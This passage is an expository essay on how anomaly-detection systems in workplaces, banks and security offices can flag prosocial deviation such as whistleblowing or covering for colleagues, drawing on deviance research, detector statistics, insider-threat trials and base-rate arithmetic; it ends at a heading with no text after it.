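# How anomaly detection can punish prosocial deviation in AI-monitored institutions

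## What anomaly detection looks for and what prosocial deviation is

Anomaly detection software flags behaviour that departs from a model of what is normal. Banks, employers, security agencies and benefit offices use it on records of what people do, reasoning that fraud, data theft and neglected work tend to leave unusual traces. But harmless conduct also leaves unusual traces, and so does some of the conduct an institution most depends on, such as a long appointment with a patient who needs an interpreter, or a report that a manager is falsifying the accounts. An institution that treats an unusual trace as proof of wrongdoing can therefore punish people for helping it.

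In a hypothetical records office, two clerks each log in at nine one evening, three hours after everyone else has gone home, open 140 case files from a colleague's caseload and save copies to a private folder. The first clerk plans to sell the files. The second has noticed that the colleague entered the wrong date on a series of cases, and is working out the corrections before the letters go out in the morning. Their activity logs match line for line. Software that analyzes only the logs cannot distinguish the two clerks, and neither can a manager who sees only the software's output.

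Anomaly detection software compares new behaviour against a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour drawn from a person's own history or that of a peer group. The anomaly score measures how far the new behaviour is from the baseline, and the system raises an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold. An alert means only that the behaviour is unusual, though people often read it as a finding of misconduct.

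Claims about what happens to people like the second clerk rest on documented cases, experiments, and arguments from how detectors work, which are not equally strong. In the documented cases, a real system flagged people and someone later established what they had done. The example of the two clerks is an argument from how detectors work. It shows that a log can fail to distinguish a thief from a helper, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

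### Three families of system

Fraud detection mostly monitors people outside the institution, such as bank customers, benefit claimants, taxpayers, and the doctors and pharmacies that bill an insurer. It uses records of payments, claims, declared income, addresses and links between accounts. An alert can lead to a blocked card, a frozen account, a demand for documents, a stopped benefit, an order to repay, or a referral to prosecutors.

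An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access uses it to harm the organisation. Insider-threat systems therefore monitor employees, contractors and officials with security clearances. The software records logins, file access, email traffic, printing and the use of removable drives, and sometimes draws on door-badge records or personnel data. An alert usually goes first to a security analyst, often without the monitored person knowing. It can lead to an interview, suspended access, the loss of a clearance, dismissal or a criminal case.

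Productivity monitoring is a form of what researchers call algorithmic management, in which software instructs, monitors or evaluates workers in place of, or alongside, a human manager. It covers warehouse pickers, call-centre agents, drivers, care workers and, increasingly, office workers. The software records time per task, idle time, location, keystrokes or the tone of a phone call, and an alert can lead to a warning, a lower rating, fewer shifts, less pay or dismissal.

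Fraud and insider-threat systems search for something rare and deliberate in a large population of innocent people. Productivity software measures everybody all day for slowness, absence and missed targets, which are common and often nobody's fault. The same act can set off more than one of these systems. The clerk who stays late to fix the dates may trigger an insider-threat alert that night for opening another person's files, and a productivity alert the next afternoon because her own caseload has slipped.

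### Learned detection and fixed rules

A person can define normal behaviour in advance, or software can learn it from data. A fixed rule might raise an alert when anyone copies more than 500 files in an hour. A quota sets a required output, such as twelve calls an hour or eight home visits a day. Learned detection uses some months of records to work out what a particular clerk, or similar clerks, usually do, and flags whatever does not fit. It may therefore flag a receptionist for copying forty files but not an archivist for copying 1,200.

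A person under observation can read a fixed rule, argue with it and plan around it, and her employer can write an exception into it, such as double time for appointments with an interpreter. A learned baseline has no written text she can contest, and it changes as other people's behaviour changes. But it can also allow for helpful work that a quota would not. If a clinic's interpreted appointments have always taken forty minutes, a baseline built on that clinic's own history treats forty minutes as normal. Neither design is generally more lenient towards unusual effort, because the outcome depends on what the baseline contains and whether anyone has written an exception into the rule.

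Many of the tools in use are fixed rules and quotas, or simpler still. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed employers about algorithmic management. Its brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, notes that the tools vary in sophistication and are "not necessarily AI-powered". The brief's definition includes software that collects data on workers without processing it. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, a news report on the same survey, makes the stronger claim that most of the tools are not AI. But a tool without AI isn't necessarily a fixed rule, since it could compare a worker with the team average. The survey asked what the tools are for and did not count learned detectors separately. So when a worker is punished under a quota for helping a customer, the case is evidence about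 quotas, and it applies to learned detection only where the mechanism is the same.

### Deviance for good ends

Management researchers have written about people like the second clerk since at least the 1980s, under various names. In a 2003 review, *Constructive and Destructive Deviance in Organizations*, Warren observed that the field had split in two. One group of scholars studied theft, sabotage and embezzlement, and another studied dissent, whistleblowing and justified disobedience. They seldom read each other, although both were describing people who departed from norms and had to resist pressure to conform. Warren defined deviance neutrally, as behaviour that departs from the norms of a reference group. Judging that behaviour requires a second standard from outside the group. Warren proposed "hypernorms", values that people hold across cultures, such as physical security and freedom,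 which researchers can look for in the standards of bodies like the United Nations. A country's laws or a firm's financial results could serve as the second standard instead, but they could lead to different verdicts.

Crossing the group's norms with the outside standard gives four categories.

| | Fits hypernorms | Violates hypernorms |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the group's norms** | Constructive conformity: most ordinary work | Destructive conformity: obeying an order to sell an unsafe product |
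| **Departs from the group's norms** | Constructive deviance: certain kinds of whistleblowing | Destructive deviance: embezzlement |

An anomaly score can at best indicate which row a person is in, and it holds no information about the column. Embezzlement and whistleblowing are both in the bottom row, so the score can't distinguish them, as with the two clerks. The top right-hand cell is perhaps worse, because destructive conformity raises no alert. If everyone else on a sales team obeys the order to sell the unsafe product, the one person who refuses will have the unusual sales figures.

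Warren also rejected the view that a departure from the norm is destructive in itself. On that view, an employee who declines to join in harassment that is normal in their office has done something wrong. An institution that punishes people based on an alert alone has adopted the same view, probably without noticing.

Warren distinguishes between norms as what a group regularly does and norms as what it formally expects. These can differ, as in a group that expects punctuality but is habitually late. A learned baseline reflects the regular behaviour, while a fixed rule states the formal expectation. Suppose a handbook requires a second signature on every payment, but only one employee insists on getting it. The fixed rule flags everyone except her, while the learned detector may flag only her. The choice of reference group matters just as much. In Warren's example, a financial trader harasses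 a colleague, which breaks the exchange's norms but fits those of the trader's own crowd. The trader's behaviour would not look unusual if it were compared only with that crowd's.

*Toward the construct definition of positive deviance* (Spreitzer and Sonenshein, 2004) distinguishes a statistical view of deviance from a normative one. In the statistical view, deviant behaviour is whatever lies far from the average. The paper's own definition is normative, and covers deliberate conduct that breaks with a reference group's norms "in honorable ways". The distinction matters for software because anomaly detection applies the statistical view. The University of Michigan Business School's *Understanding the Impact of Positive Deviance in Work Organizations* summarises the article's three conditions for the normative view: the act is voluntary, it departs significantly from the group's norms, and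 the intention behind it is honourable, whatever the outcome. A log may support a guess about the first two conditions, but it provides no information about intention.

Morrison narrowed the subject from norms to rules. *Doing the Job Well* (2006) introduced "pro-social rule breaking", which means breaking a rule to benefit the organisation or one of its stakeholders, and used interviews to sort it into three types: breaking a rule to do the job more efficiently, to help a colleague or subordinate, and to give a customer better service. *Breaking rules for the right reasons?* (Dahling, Chau and colleagues, 2012) specifies that the rule must be explicit and in force, so breaking a rule out of ignorance does not count, nor does breaking one that everyone thinks no longer applies. Helping must also be the main motive. In the paper's example, a waiter keeps an upset customer by giving them a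 free dessert against the restaurant's policy.

Well-meaning rule-breaking seems to be common. Dahling and colleagues report that in one of Morrison's studies, about 64% of participants could describe a time when they had done it. That figure relies on people's accounts of their own motives, which are likely to be generous, and it doesn't show how often they did it. When Morrison gave participants invented workplace scenarios, they were more likely to say they would break the rule if the job allowed a lot of autonomy, or if the scenario mentioned that other employees had already broken it. When a helpful breach becomes common practice, detection software that learns from employees' behavior treats it as part of the baseline and raises no alert, so the software is most likely to catch the person who does it alone.

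*Constructive Deviance in Organizations* (Vadera, Pratt and Mishra, 2013) reviews the many names this behaviour had acquired and treats constructive deviance as an umbrella term for them, covering whistleblowing, pro-social rule breaking, speaking up, taking charge, creative work, "issue selling" (getting leaders to attend to a problem) and several more. Under its definition, the behaviour must depart from the reference group's norms, conform to hypernorms and benefit the reference group. Spreitzer and Sonenshein don't require that benefit, since for them an honourable intention is enough, so the two definitions can classify the same act differently. An accountant who reports a fraud that her whole department has been profiting from has acted honourably, but whether she has benefited her reference group depends on whether that group is the department or the company.

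### Three kinds of prosocial deviation

Prosocial deviation is conduct that departs from a norm or rule and is meant to help others or the institution. It is narrower than benign deviation, which is unusual conduct that does no harm, whether or not it helps anyone. For example, an employee might log in at three in the morning because she is visiting family in another time zone. An alert about her is a nuisance to her, but an alert about someone who was helping a patient may also harm the next patient, if the helper decides not to take that risk again.

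For a reader of logs and alerts, three kinds are worth keeping apart.

*Unusual but permitted effort* breaks no rule. The nurse with the interpreted appointment is one example, and the late-working clerk is another, provided she had permission to open the files. Spreitzer and Sonenshein would not count most such effort as positive deviance, because they regard everyday helpfulness as a small extension of the job rather than a real departure from norms. Software that scores rarity measures only distance from the baseline, which may be large even when the effort is morally minor.

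Morrison studies *rule-breaking for someone else's benefit*. Examples are the waiter's dessert and a clerk who lends her password to a locked-out colleague on payday. Fixed rules catch this kind of deviation directly, which is partly fair, since someone did break a rule.

*Disclosure of wrongdoing* means telling a manager, a regulator or the public about illegal or unethical practice. Warren describes it as a departure from norms of silence. People who disclose wrongdoing usually gather evidence first so that others will believe them. To do this, they open and copy documents outside their normal work, which looks like theft in an access log.

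The kinds overlap, since an employee may have to break a confidentiality rule to disclose a crime. They also differ in whether an alert counts as a false positive, meaning that the person has done nothing of the kind the system looks for. The alert about the nurse is plainly a false positive. The alert about the clerk who lent her password is a false positive if the system is meant to detect data thieves, but not if it is meant to detect shared passwords. An institution cannot say how accurate the system is until it decides which of these the system is meant to detect.

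### Disputed motives and well-meant harm

All of these definitions depend on motive or benefit, and people disagree about both. Dahling and colleagues say that the same whistleblowing disclosure is constructive if the person wanted to warn shareholders and destructive if she wanted revenge for being fired. Many real cases will involve both motives. *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, Gill's review based on 254 publications, allows for mixed motives by counting an act as pro-social even if it brings personal reward, so long as the reward comes second to the wish to help. Gill also complains that much of the literature treats breaches as easy to sort into constructive and destructive, when the rule-breaker, the supervisor and the customer may each classify the same breach differently. Some people have more influence than others over which classification is accepted. In a monitored workplace,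 the person who reads the alert has a lot of influence and often knows the least about the circumstances.

Good intentions can also do damage. Warren notes that an influential account of prosocial behaviour would include destroying documents that the firm has a duty to keep, provided the act helped the firm and lay outside the job description. Warren also describes an engineer who re-plumbed cruise ships so that they could dump waste illegally, which was ingenious and useful to the company but destructive by any standard that considers harm to the sea. Bryant, Davis and colleagues argue in *When rule makers become rule breakers* that managers who bend rules for kind reasons can leave their staff feeling unfairly treated. Their model is conceptual and has no data behind it, but the mechanism is plausible because a favour for one employee is an exception that others did not get. *Reconstructing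 Constructive Deviance* suggests that scholars may be optimistic about the subject partly because its vocabulary is flattering. It is harder to oppose "courageous principled action" than ignoring procedure. That literature has not settled how much constructive deviance an organisation can tolerate before it falls into disorder.

A hospital has good reason to know that its staff share passwords, even when they do it to get a patient treated sooner. The case against punishing prosocial deviation therefore has to be about what the hospital may conclude from an alert and what it does next, not about whether the software should have flagged the behavior.

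### How common the systems are

The best cross-country figures cover the productivity family and come from a survey presented in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). According to Stan, the polling company Ipsos carried out the survey in the summer of 2024. It covered 6,047 firms in six countries, and mid-level managers answered for workplaces with at least 20 people. The survey counted a firm as an adopter if it used software for at least one of 15 purposes, ranging from drawing up rotas to sanctioning poor performance.

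On that count, 90% of American firms are adopters, but only 40% of Japanese ones. The four European countries fall in between, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, with Germany and Spain both at 78%. But drawing up a rota doesn't punish anyone, and the differences between countries widen as the uses become more serious. The figures for sanctions below come from the survey, as reported by Stan. The figures for conversations also appear in TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD.

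| Share of firms using software to… | United States | France, Germany, Italy, Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruct, monitor or evaluate (any tool) | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

Within Europe, monitoring ranges from 64% of firms in Germany to 71% in France, and evaluation from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. The OECD brief gives a misleading adoption rate of 14% for sanctioning tools across all countries. The figures in the table do average 14% when the six countries are weighted equally, but the United States accounts for four fifths of the total. Software that penalises workers is normal in American firms of this size and rare in the other five countries. More than three quarters of the American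 firms also use ten or more of the 15 tools.

Managers generally like the tools. Of those whose firms use them, 60% say their own decisions have improved. Nearly two thirds also report at least one worry. The most common are that nobody is clearly accountable when a decision is wrong (28%), that they can't follow the software's logic (27%), and that workers' health is poorly protected (27%).

A survey of managers has limits that matter for the two clerks. It counts firms that have a tool but gives little information about how many workers the tool covers or how often it leads to a penalty. It cannot show whether the people the software flagged had done anything wrong, because the manager may never have found out. Mid-level managers may also not know which tools the security department runs. Other surveys give very different totals. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research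 service, compares several. In one survey of workers, algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers, and in another it affected 51.3%. In a survey of enterprises, only 14.5% of firms used it. The surveys differ in wording, definitions and respondents, and EPRS advises caution with all the figures.

The OECD's list of 15 uses includes neither fraud detection nor the search for insider threats, so the adoption rates don't measure how many bank customers, benefit claimants or officials with security clearances are monitored by these two kinds of system.

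## How a detector scores unusual behaviour

Fraud, insider-threat and productivity software has to turn a log of events into numbers before it can compare anyone with a baseline. PRODIGAL, an insider-threat research system funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a useful example because its designers published the details. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe its use on the records of about 5,500 people at a company they could not name.

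### From log to ranking

Monitoring software on the company's workstations recorded logins, file access, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing. Each employee generated about 1,000 such actions a day, and the whole company generated 5.5 million. The researchers condensed each person's daily log into numbers called features. PRODIGAL had more than 100, including how many attachments a person emailed, how many workstations she logged on to, and what share of her file activity involved removable drives.

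This step discards most of what happened that day. The second clerk was correcting a colleague's dates that evening, but the features record one login at nine o'clock, 140 files opened and 140 files copied. No feature records that the dates were wrong or that the letters were due in the morning.

A retired US intelligence officer helped to choose PRODIGAL's features by working out what malicious insiders want (to destroy, misuse or steal information) and what traces they would leave. The features were therefore chosen to detect harm, and the system counts visits to blacklisted websites but not how many colleagues someone has helped. However, most traces of theft are ordinary acts, such as copying files, that people also do when helping others.

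The next choice is the baseline. Tests of PRODIGAL compared each person's day with that person's other days, with everyone else's activity on the same day, and with the activity of a peer group. Comparing everyone on the same day keeps a company-wide rush at the end of the quarter from looking unusual, but a person's own history worked best in these tests. The choice of baseline also changes who ranks as most unusual. Someone who has always worked nights looks unusual compared with her peers, but a comparison with her own past would not flag her. Someone who took over a sick colleague's caseload last week may stand out only when compared with her own past.

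The software then scores each person or each day and sorts the scores, and an analyst reads from the top. How far down she should read depends on how rare misconduct is.

### One feature, then several

The simplest score is the z-score, which measures a single feature in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the person's value, μ is the baseline's mean, and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around the mean. Suppose that across a chain of pharmacies, pharmacists' average appointment times have a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. One pharmacist averages 35 minutes because nearly all her patients need an interpreter. Her score is (35 − 20) / 5 = 3. A colleague who leaves each appointment open on the screen while he reads the news also averages 35 minutes, so he scores 3 as well. If the averages follow a bell curve, only about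 one pharmacist in 740 scores that high, so both really are unusual.

*Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* unintentionally illustrates how little a high z-score can mean. Greitzer and Ferryman used software to score 167 people on traits such as neuroticism and lack of agreeableness, based on the vocabulary of their emails. They didn't know whether any of the 167 had done wrong, so they added texts by six notorious people, including the spy Aldrich Ames, the American revolutionary turncoat Benedict Arnold, and Adolf Hitler. The six had the highest neuroticism scores and ranked near the top on the other scales. But an eighteenth-century general writes differently from a modern office worker, so a loyal general's letters might have scored just as high. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge the differences in format and era, and offer the exercise mainly as a demonstration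 of the statistics.

With several features, the usual extension of the z-score is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Now x and μ are lists of values, one per feature, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two features with correlation r, the formula reduces to

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

The distance depends heavily on how the measures are correlated. Pharmacists with longer appointments normally have fewer per day, so suppose the correlation between the two is r = −0.8. A pharmacist two standard deviations above average on length and two below on number gets a distance of about 2.1. Another pharmacist is two above on both because she works through lunch and stays late so that everyone is seen. Her distance is about 6.3, three times as large, because pharmacists with long appointments rarely have so many.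 A pharmacist who invents appointments to pad his figures could get the same distance.

### Methods for less tidy data

A Gaussian mixture model suits people who have several kinds of normal day, which a single bell curve describes badly. A clerk, for example, may have office days, days at home and a frantic day at the end of each month. The model describes the baseline as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. A day scores as anomalous if it falls where the clouds are thin, even if each of its values is unremarkable alone.

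In *Insider-Threat Detection using Gaussian Mixture Models and Sensitivity Profiles*, Al Tabash and Happa fitted a Gaussian mixture model to each employee in a simulated company, using ten counts for every hour. Their system flags an hour if the combination of counts is improbable, or if the z-score of any one count is too high. One simulated employee averaged about 0.15 emails an hour with people outside the company, with a variance of about 0.12. In one hour the employee exchanged four emails about a job with a competitor, which gives a z-score of about 11, the same score that four emails to find an interpreter for a patient would get.

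In the same test, two simulated IT administrators stole their supervisor's password, logged in under the supervisor's name and sent an email that caused panic across the company. The system flagged this as unusual behaviour by the supervisor, and Al Tabash and Happa rightly count it as a successful detection. But the alert is attached to the supervisor's account, so a manager who treated it as a finding of misconduct would start with the wrong person.

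An isolation forest scores each record by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest, without modelling normal behaviour. It picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value, and keeps cutting this way until every record is alone. It then repeats the process many times with different random cuts. A record with few neighbours ends up alone after few cuts, and the fewer cuts it needs on average, the more anomalous its score. If one pharmacist averages 35 minutes per appointment and all the others are spread between 15 and 25, a random cut on appointment length has an even chance of separating her from everyone else.

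An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. Its developers train it on normal records, so it rebuilds common patterns well. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt copy. If a day is unlike those in the training data, the network rebuilds its record poorly and the score is high.

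### Why rarity has no moral direction

All these scores depend only on the feature values and the baseline, so they can't separate the two clerks if both have the same baseline. A more sophisticated algorithm can't fix this, because it uses the same numbers. The sign of a z-score doesn't help either, since it shows only whether a value is above or below the mean, and the Mahalanobis distance removes the sign by squaring the differences.

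Rarity can still be evidence. Bayes' rule shows when:

P(misconduct | x) = p(x | misconduct) × P(misconduct) / p(x)

A detector without labelled cases estimates something like p(x), which is how common a behaviour is. A small p(x) makes misconduct more likely only if wrongdoers behave that way fairly often, and the detector has no estimate of how often they do, or of how often people behave that way while helping somebody. If most clerks who open 140 files at night are fixing mistakes, most alerts for that behaviour will be about clerks fixing mistakes.

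In a 1987 paper that started much of this research, Dorothy Denning proposed that security violations would show up as abnormal use of a system. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, argue that later researchers also assumed the reverse, that abnormal use is probably a violation. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Gates and Taylor were writing about attacks on computer networks, but the mistake is the same when a detector monitors employees. They also note that what counts as malicious depends on local policy. File-sharing traffic may be forbidden at a military site and normal at a university, so the same score can call for opposite responses.

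People who build detectors generally know that unusual behaviour is not always important, but the people who receive the alerts may not. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) states that "not all outliers are anomalies", and uses "anomalies" only for cases that matter to the user. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) leaves it to an analyst to examine the outliers and decide which ones count.

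### What could supply the direction

According to *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), most anomaly detection works without labelled cases, although even a small number can improve it a lot. The 2017 paper on feedback describes a method in which an expert marks records as interesting or not, and the isolation forest adjusts its scores to match.

Confirmed insiders are scarce, and confirmed helpers are scarcer because hardly anyone keeps a list of them. When an analyst clears someone, the usual label is "false positive", which covers both the employee whose clock was wrong and the one who saved the morning's letters. Software that learns from such labels can at best learn to ignore the second employee. It also learns the analyst's opinions, so if she thinks working late is suspicious, the adjusted scores will reflect that.

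A pharmacy chain could use outcome data to check whether the slow pharmacist's patients take their medicines correctly and end up in hospital less often. But these data arrive months later and are usually held by another organisation, and the outcomes depend on much besides the pharmacist.

Context is often the most practical remedy, and it can be as simple as a rota or a list of who is covering for whom. Senator and colleagues say that the facts needed to explain odd-looking computer use are often in personnel records, organisational charts, project assignments and working hours. PRODIGAL's data came from workstations, and privacy rules often restrict access to information about individuals. But to clear an innocent employee, the employer may have to collect even more information about her.

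Al Tabash and Happa let the analyst supply some of the context by hand. Their system has a "new project" setting, which loosens the limits on late work, emails and file copying, and an "acting for another employee" setting, which temporarily applies the absent colleague's baseline. The second would suit the clerk with the 140 files, provided that somebody told the analyst what she was doing. In a trial with five security researchers, the system presented 36 anomalous employees, one of whom was an insider. All five found the insider, but three did so only after the organisers gave them a clue from outside the logs. The trial was tiny and used an invented company, but it suggests that people reading alerts need more than the score.

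### Comparing the pharmacist with the right people

Suppose the pharmacy chain records which appointments use an interpreter, and these average 34 minutes, with a standard deviation of 6. If the detector compares the pharmacist's appointments only with other pharmacists' interpreted appointments, she scores (35 − 34) / 6, or about 0.2. Her colleague with the newspaper, whose patients don't need an interpreter, still scores 3.

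This comparison can also catch people the old one missed. A pharmacist who hurries interpreted patients out in 20 minutes scores 0 against the whole chain, but −2.3 against other interpreted appointments. But an idler who sees patients with interpreters, and whose appointments last 35 minutes, now scores 0.2 and is no longer flagged. The better baseline removes a misleading difference, but the score still measures only how far a pharmacist is from that baseline.

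It also depends on someone knowing that interpreters affect appointment length. Appointments may also run long because the patient has dementia, has just started a complicated medicine or wants to talk about a bereavement, and the chain may record none of these. Every extra condition also makes the peer group smaller. If the true standard deviation is 6 minutes and the baseline contains only five pharmacists, the estimated standard deviation will typically fall between about 2 and 10 minutes (a 95% range, assuming a bell curve). A pharmacist who averages ten minutes more than the group could score from 1 to almost 5, depending on which five colleagues she has. With 100 pharmacists in the baseline, her score would typically fall between about 1.5 and 1.9.

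Large groups cause a different problem, because a score can reflect who someone is more than what she did. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) examined a detector that scores each day by how poorly a language model predicts the text of the log, which included fields about the worker's place in the organisation and her personality. Angdembay compared the days on which insiders misbehaved with the same people's ordinary days. The detector ranked the day of misbehaviour higher 68% of the time when the score covered all the fields, and so partly measured how unusual the worker's position and personality were. That figure was 85% when the score covered only her activity.

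### Two trials on real company data

PRODIGAL's data contained no known malicious insiders, so an independent "red team" used patterns from past cases to add invented theft to the records of real employees. It did this for 13 users in September 2012 and six in October. The researchers treated everything else as legitimate, which was reasonable because malicious insiders are rare.

The study's best result was an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen planted day outranked a randomly chosen other day about 98% of the time. Yet only two of the 50 highest-ranked days were planted. The other 48 came from people doing their real work in some unusual way. The study assumes they were innocent and does not investigate what they were doing, so some of them may have been helping someone.

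A different detector in the same project looked for a specific scenario in which a ringleader recruits colleagues to steal designs and start a rival firm. The red team's main plot turned out to be similar. In September this detector placed nine planted days in its top 50, against two for the method with that month's highest AUC, even though its own AUC was only 0.806. Rarity alone doesn't show whether unusual behaviour is harmful. Including a description of theft helped the detector make that distinction, at least for the kind of theft described.

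In *Insider-threat detection*, Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022) describe running a University of Oxford system in three multinational companies for six months each. The system kept a profile of each user's normal days and merged overlapping features into a smaller set before measuring how far each new day deviated from that profile. A day between one and three standard deviations from normal produced a medium alert, and a day more than three away produced a severe one.

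The design also included a profile for each job role, so that the software could compare accountants with other accountants. None of the three companies had a usable structured record of people's positions, so the researchers had to put everyone in a single role, and the comparison produced nothing of interest. If large multinationals can't supply job titles, a record of who needed an interpreter seems unlikely to be available.

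At the first company, an IT services firm, the system learned from 30 days of data and then raised 24,951 alerts over the next 70, about 356 a day. The alerts involved 3,284 of the 4,330 users. The researchers had switched on more kinds of alert than a working system would need, so the total is inflated. But they also found that real behaviour varies much more than simulated behaviour, for which a limit of three standard deviations had been enough. When they extended the learning period to 60 days, a different employee had the most alerts, because most of the first employee's odd behaviour now fell inside the baseline.

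The company's security analysts investigated some of the most extreme cases. One employee had decrypted more than 35,000 files, which triggered both a fixed rule and the learned detector. The analysts were alarmed that they had not noticed, but then found that the employee had been copying non-sensitive files to different hard drives for legitimate purposes. Nine other people had each decrypted more than 10,000 files in a day, and those alerts were also false positives. Another employee triggered 54 alerts in two days with a mixture of email, file and device activity that looked like data theft. The analysts judged these alerts to be false positives and linked them to an unusual working schedule.

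These are documented cases of benign deviation at the top of a real ranking. They don't show that any employees were helping someone, and the analysts checked only a selection of the alerts. The other two companies add little on this point. At the second, staff acted out eight attacks, and the system found the only one in the data it could test. At the third, privacy concerns prevented the analysts from giving feedback on individual alerts. Erola and colleagues seem to have foreseen how others might read their results, since their agreements with all three companies barred anyone from using an alert to incriminate an employee.

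### Simulated offices

Few companies release their records like this, so researchers often use the CERT dataset, simulated office records released by Carnegie Mellon University. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, calls it the canonical benchmark for insider-threat detection. The popular version r4.2 covers 1,000 simulated employees over 17 months. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) counts 70 malicious employees and 7,323 malicious actions.

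In *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery*, Cain and Beadles (2026) tested an autoencoder on this version. They turned each employee's day into a grid of 24 hours by 12 features, in which most cells were empty. An ordinary autoencoder mostly learns to rebuild the empty cells. Theirs separately rebuilds a map of which cells contain any activity. This raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more attacks with fewer false alarms, from 0.23 to 0.71 (a perfect detector would score 1). Adding the amount of activity to the score barely improved detection. The useful signal was which kinds of activity occurred at which hours, and the same signal would single out a clerk working at nine in the evening.

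Cain and Beadles report settings at which the system raises no false alarms. However, they trained and tested it only on employees who carry out an attack at some point in the simulation, because they wanted to see whether it could detect a change in a person's behaviour. They left out the 930 or so employees who never do anything wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often the system would flag them.

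Detecting attacks is also easier in CERT than in real life. *Dataset and Source Code*, the web page for a newer simulated dataset called ChimeraLog, reports that existing detectors average 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog, using a score that combines precision with the share of attacks found. The accompanying paper, *Chimera* (2025), finds CERT's working patterns realistic but its content largely meaningless. Glasser and Lindauer, who built CERT, explain in *Bridging the Gap* that they filled emails and web pages with words, and later whole sentences, picked to match a mix of topics. Such a dataset is very unlikely to contain an email in which the clerk explains why she needs the 140 files.

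Glasser and Lindauer also admit that their settings for how people behave were "largely ad hoc", because they had no comparable real data. In their example, simulated data can test whether a detector finds the heaviest 0.1% of USB drive users, but not whether those users are more likely to be malicious, because the people who built the simulation decided that.

The same reasoning applies to helpful people. Glasser and Lindauer worked with counter-intelligence experts to write scripts for the bad employees, but they describe no scripts for an employee who covers for a sick colleague or gathers evidence of fraud. A researcher could add such scripts, but the scores would reflect only that researcher's guess about how helpful people behave. To find out how helpful people actually score, someone has to take alerts from a real workplace and ask what each person was doing, as the analysts at the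 IT services firm did for a few of their alerts.

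## Base rates and thresholds

A system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and what a manager can conclude from an unchecked alert depends on it. Three numbers determine precision. The base rate, b, is the share of people who actually are what the system is meant to detect. The detection rate, d, is the share of those people whom the system flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else whom it flags.

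In a workforce of N people, N × b are wrongdoers, and the system flags N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) are innocent, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts cancels N and gives Bayes' rule:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When misconduct is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so most alerts are false whenever the false-positive rate, f, is larger than the base rate times the detection rate, b × d. Suppose that five employees in 10,000 are thieves and the system catches 80% of them, or four. False alerts outnumber correct ones if the system flags more than about four innocent people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags about 100, or 25 for every thief it catches.

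### Two intrusions a day

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to a small computer network with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. He assumed that the network produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm for only one harmless item in 100,000, then

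precision = 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

Even with this nearly perfect detector, a third of alarms are false. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision falls only to 58%. The false-positive rate affects precision far more. At one in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates between ten and 1,000 times higher than his target of one in 100,000. A single summary score can hide differences in false-positive rates. In *OrgForge-IT*, two language models tied on F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks found, although one had a false-positive rate of 2.1% and the other 81.3%.

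Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring the alarm. He knew of no experiments on security staff and relied on research in industrial control rooms, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a later experiment by Dutt and colleagues with a similar result. One group trained on simulated alarms of which 52% were real, and another on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group trained on the 12% set missed more of the real threats and also raised more false alarms. A jaded analyst may help the clerk with the 140 files by ignoring her alert, or may harm her by skipping the phone call that would clear her.

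Axelsson's figures are assumptions about attacks on a network, and they count events. An employer usually cares about people, who generate events every day. Suppose a system scores each employee daily and flags an innocent one on one day in 1,000. If the days are independent, an innocent employee's chance of at least one alert over 250 working days is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a system that flags more than a fifth of innocent staff each year.

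### The same test in two populations

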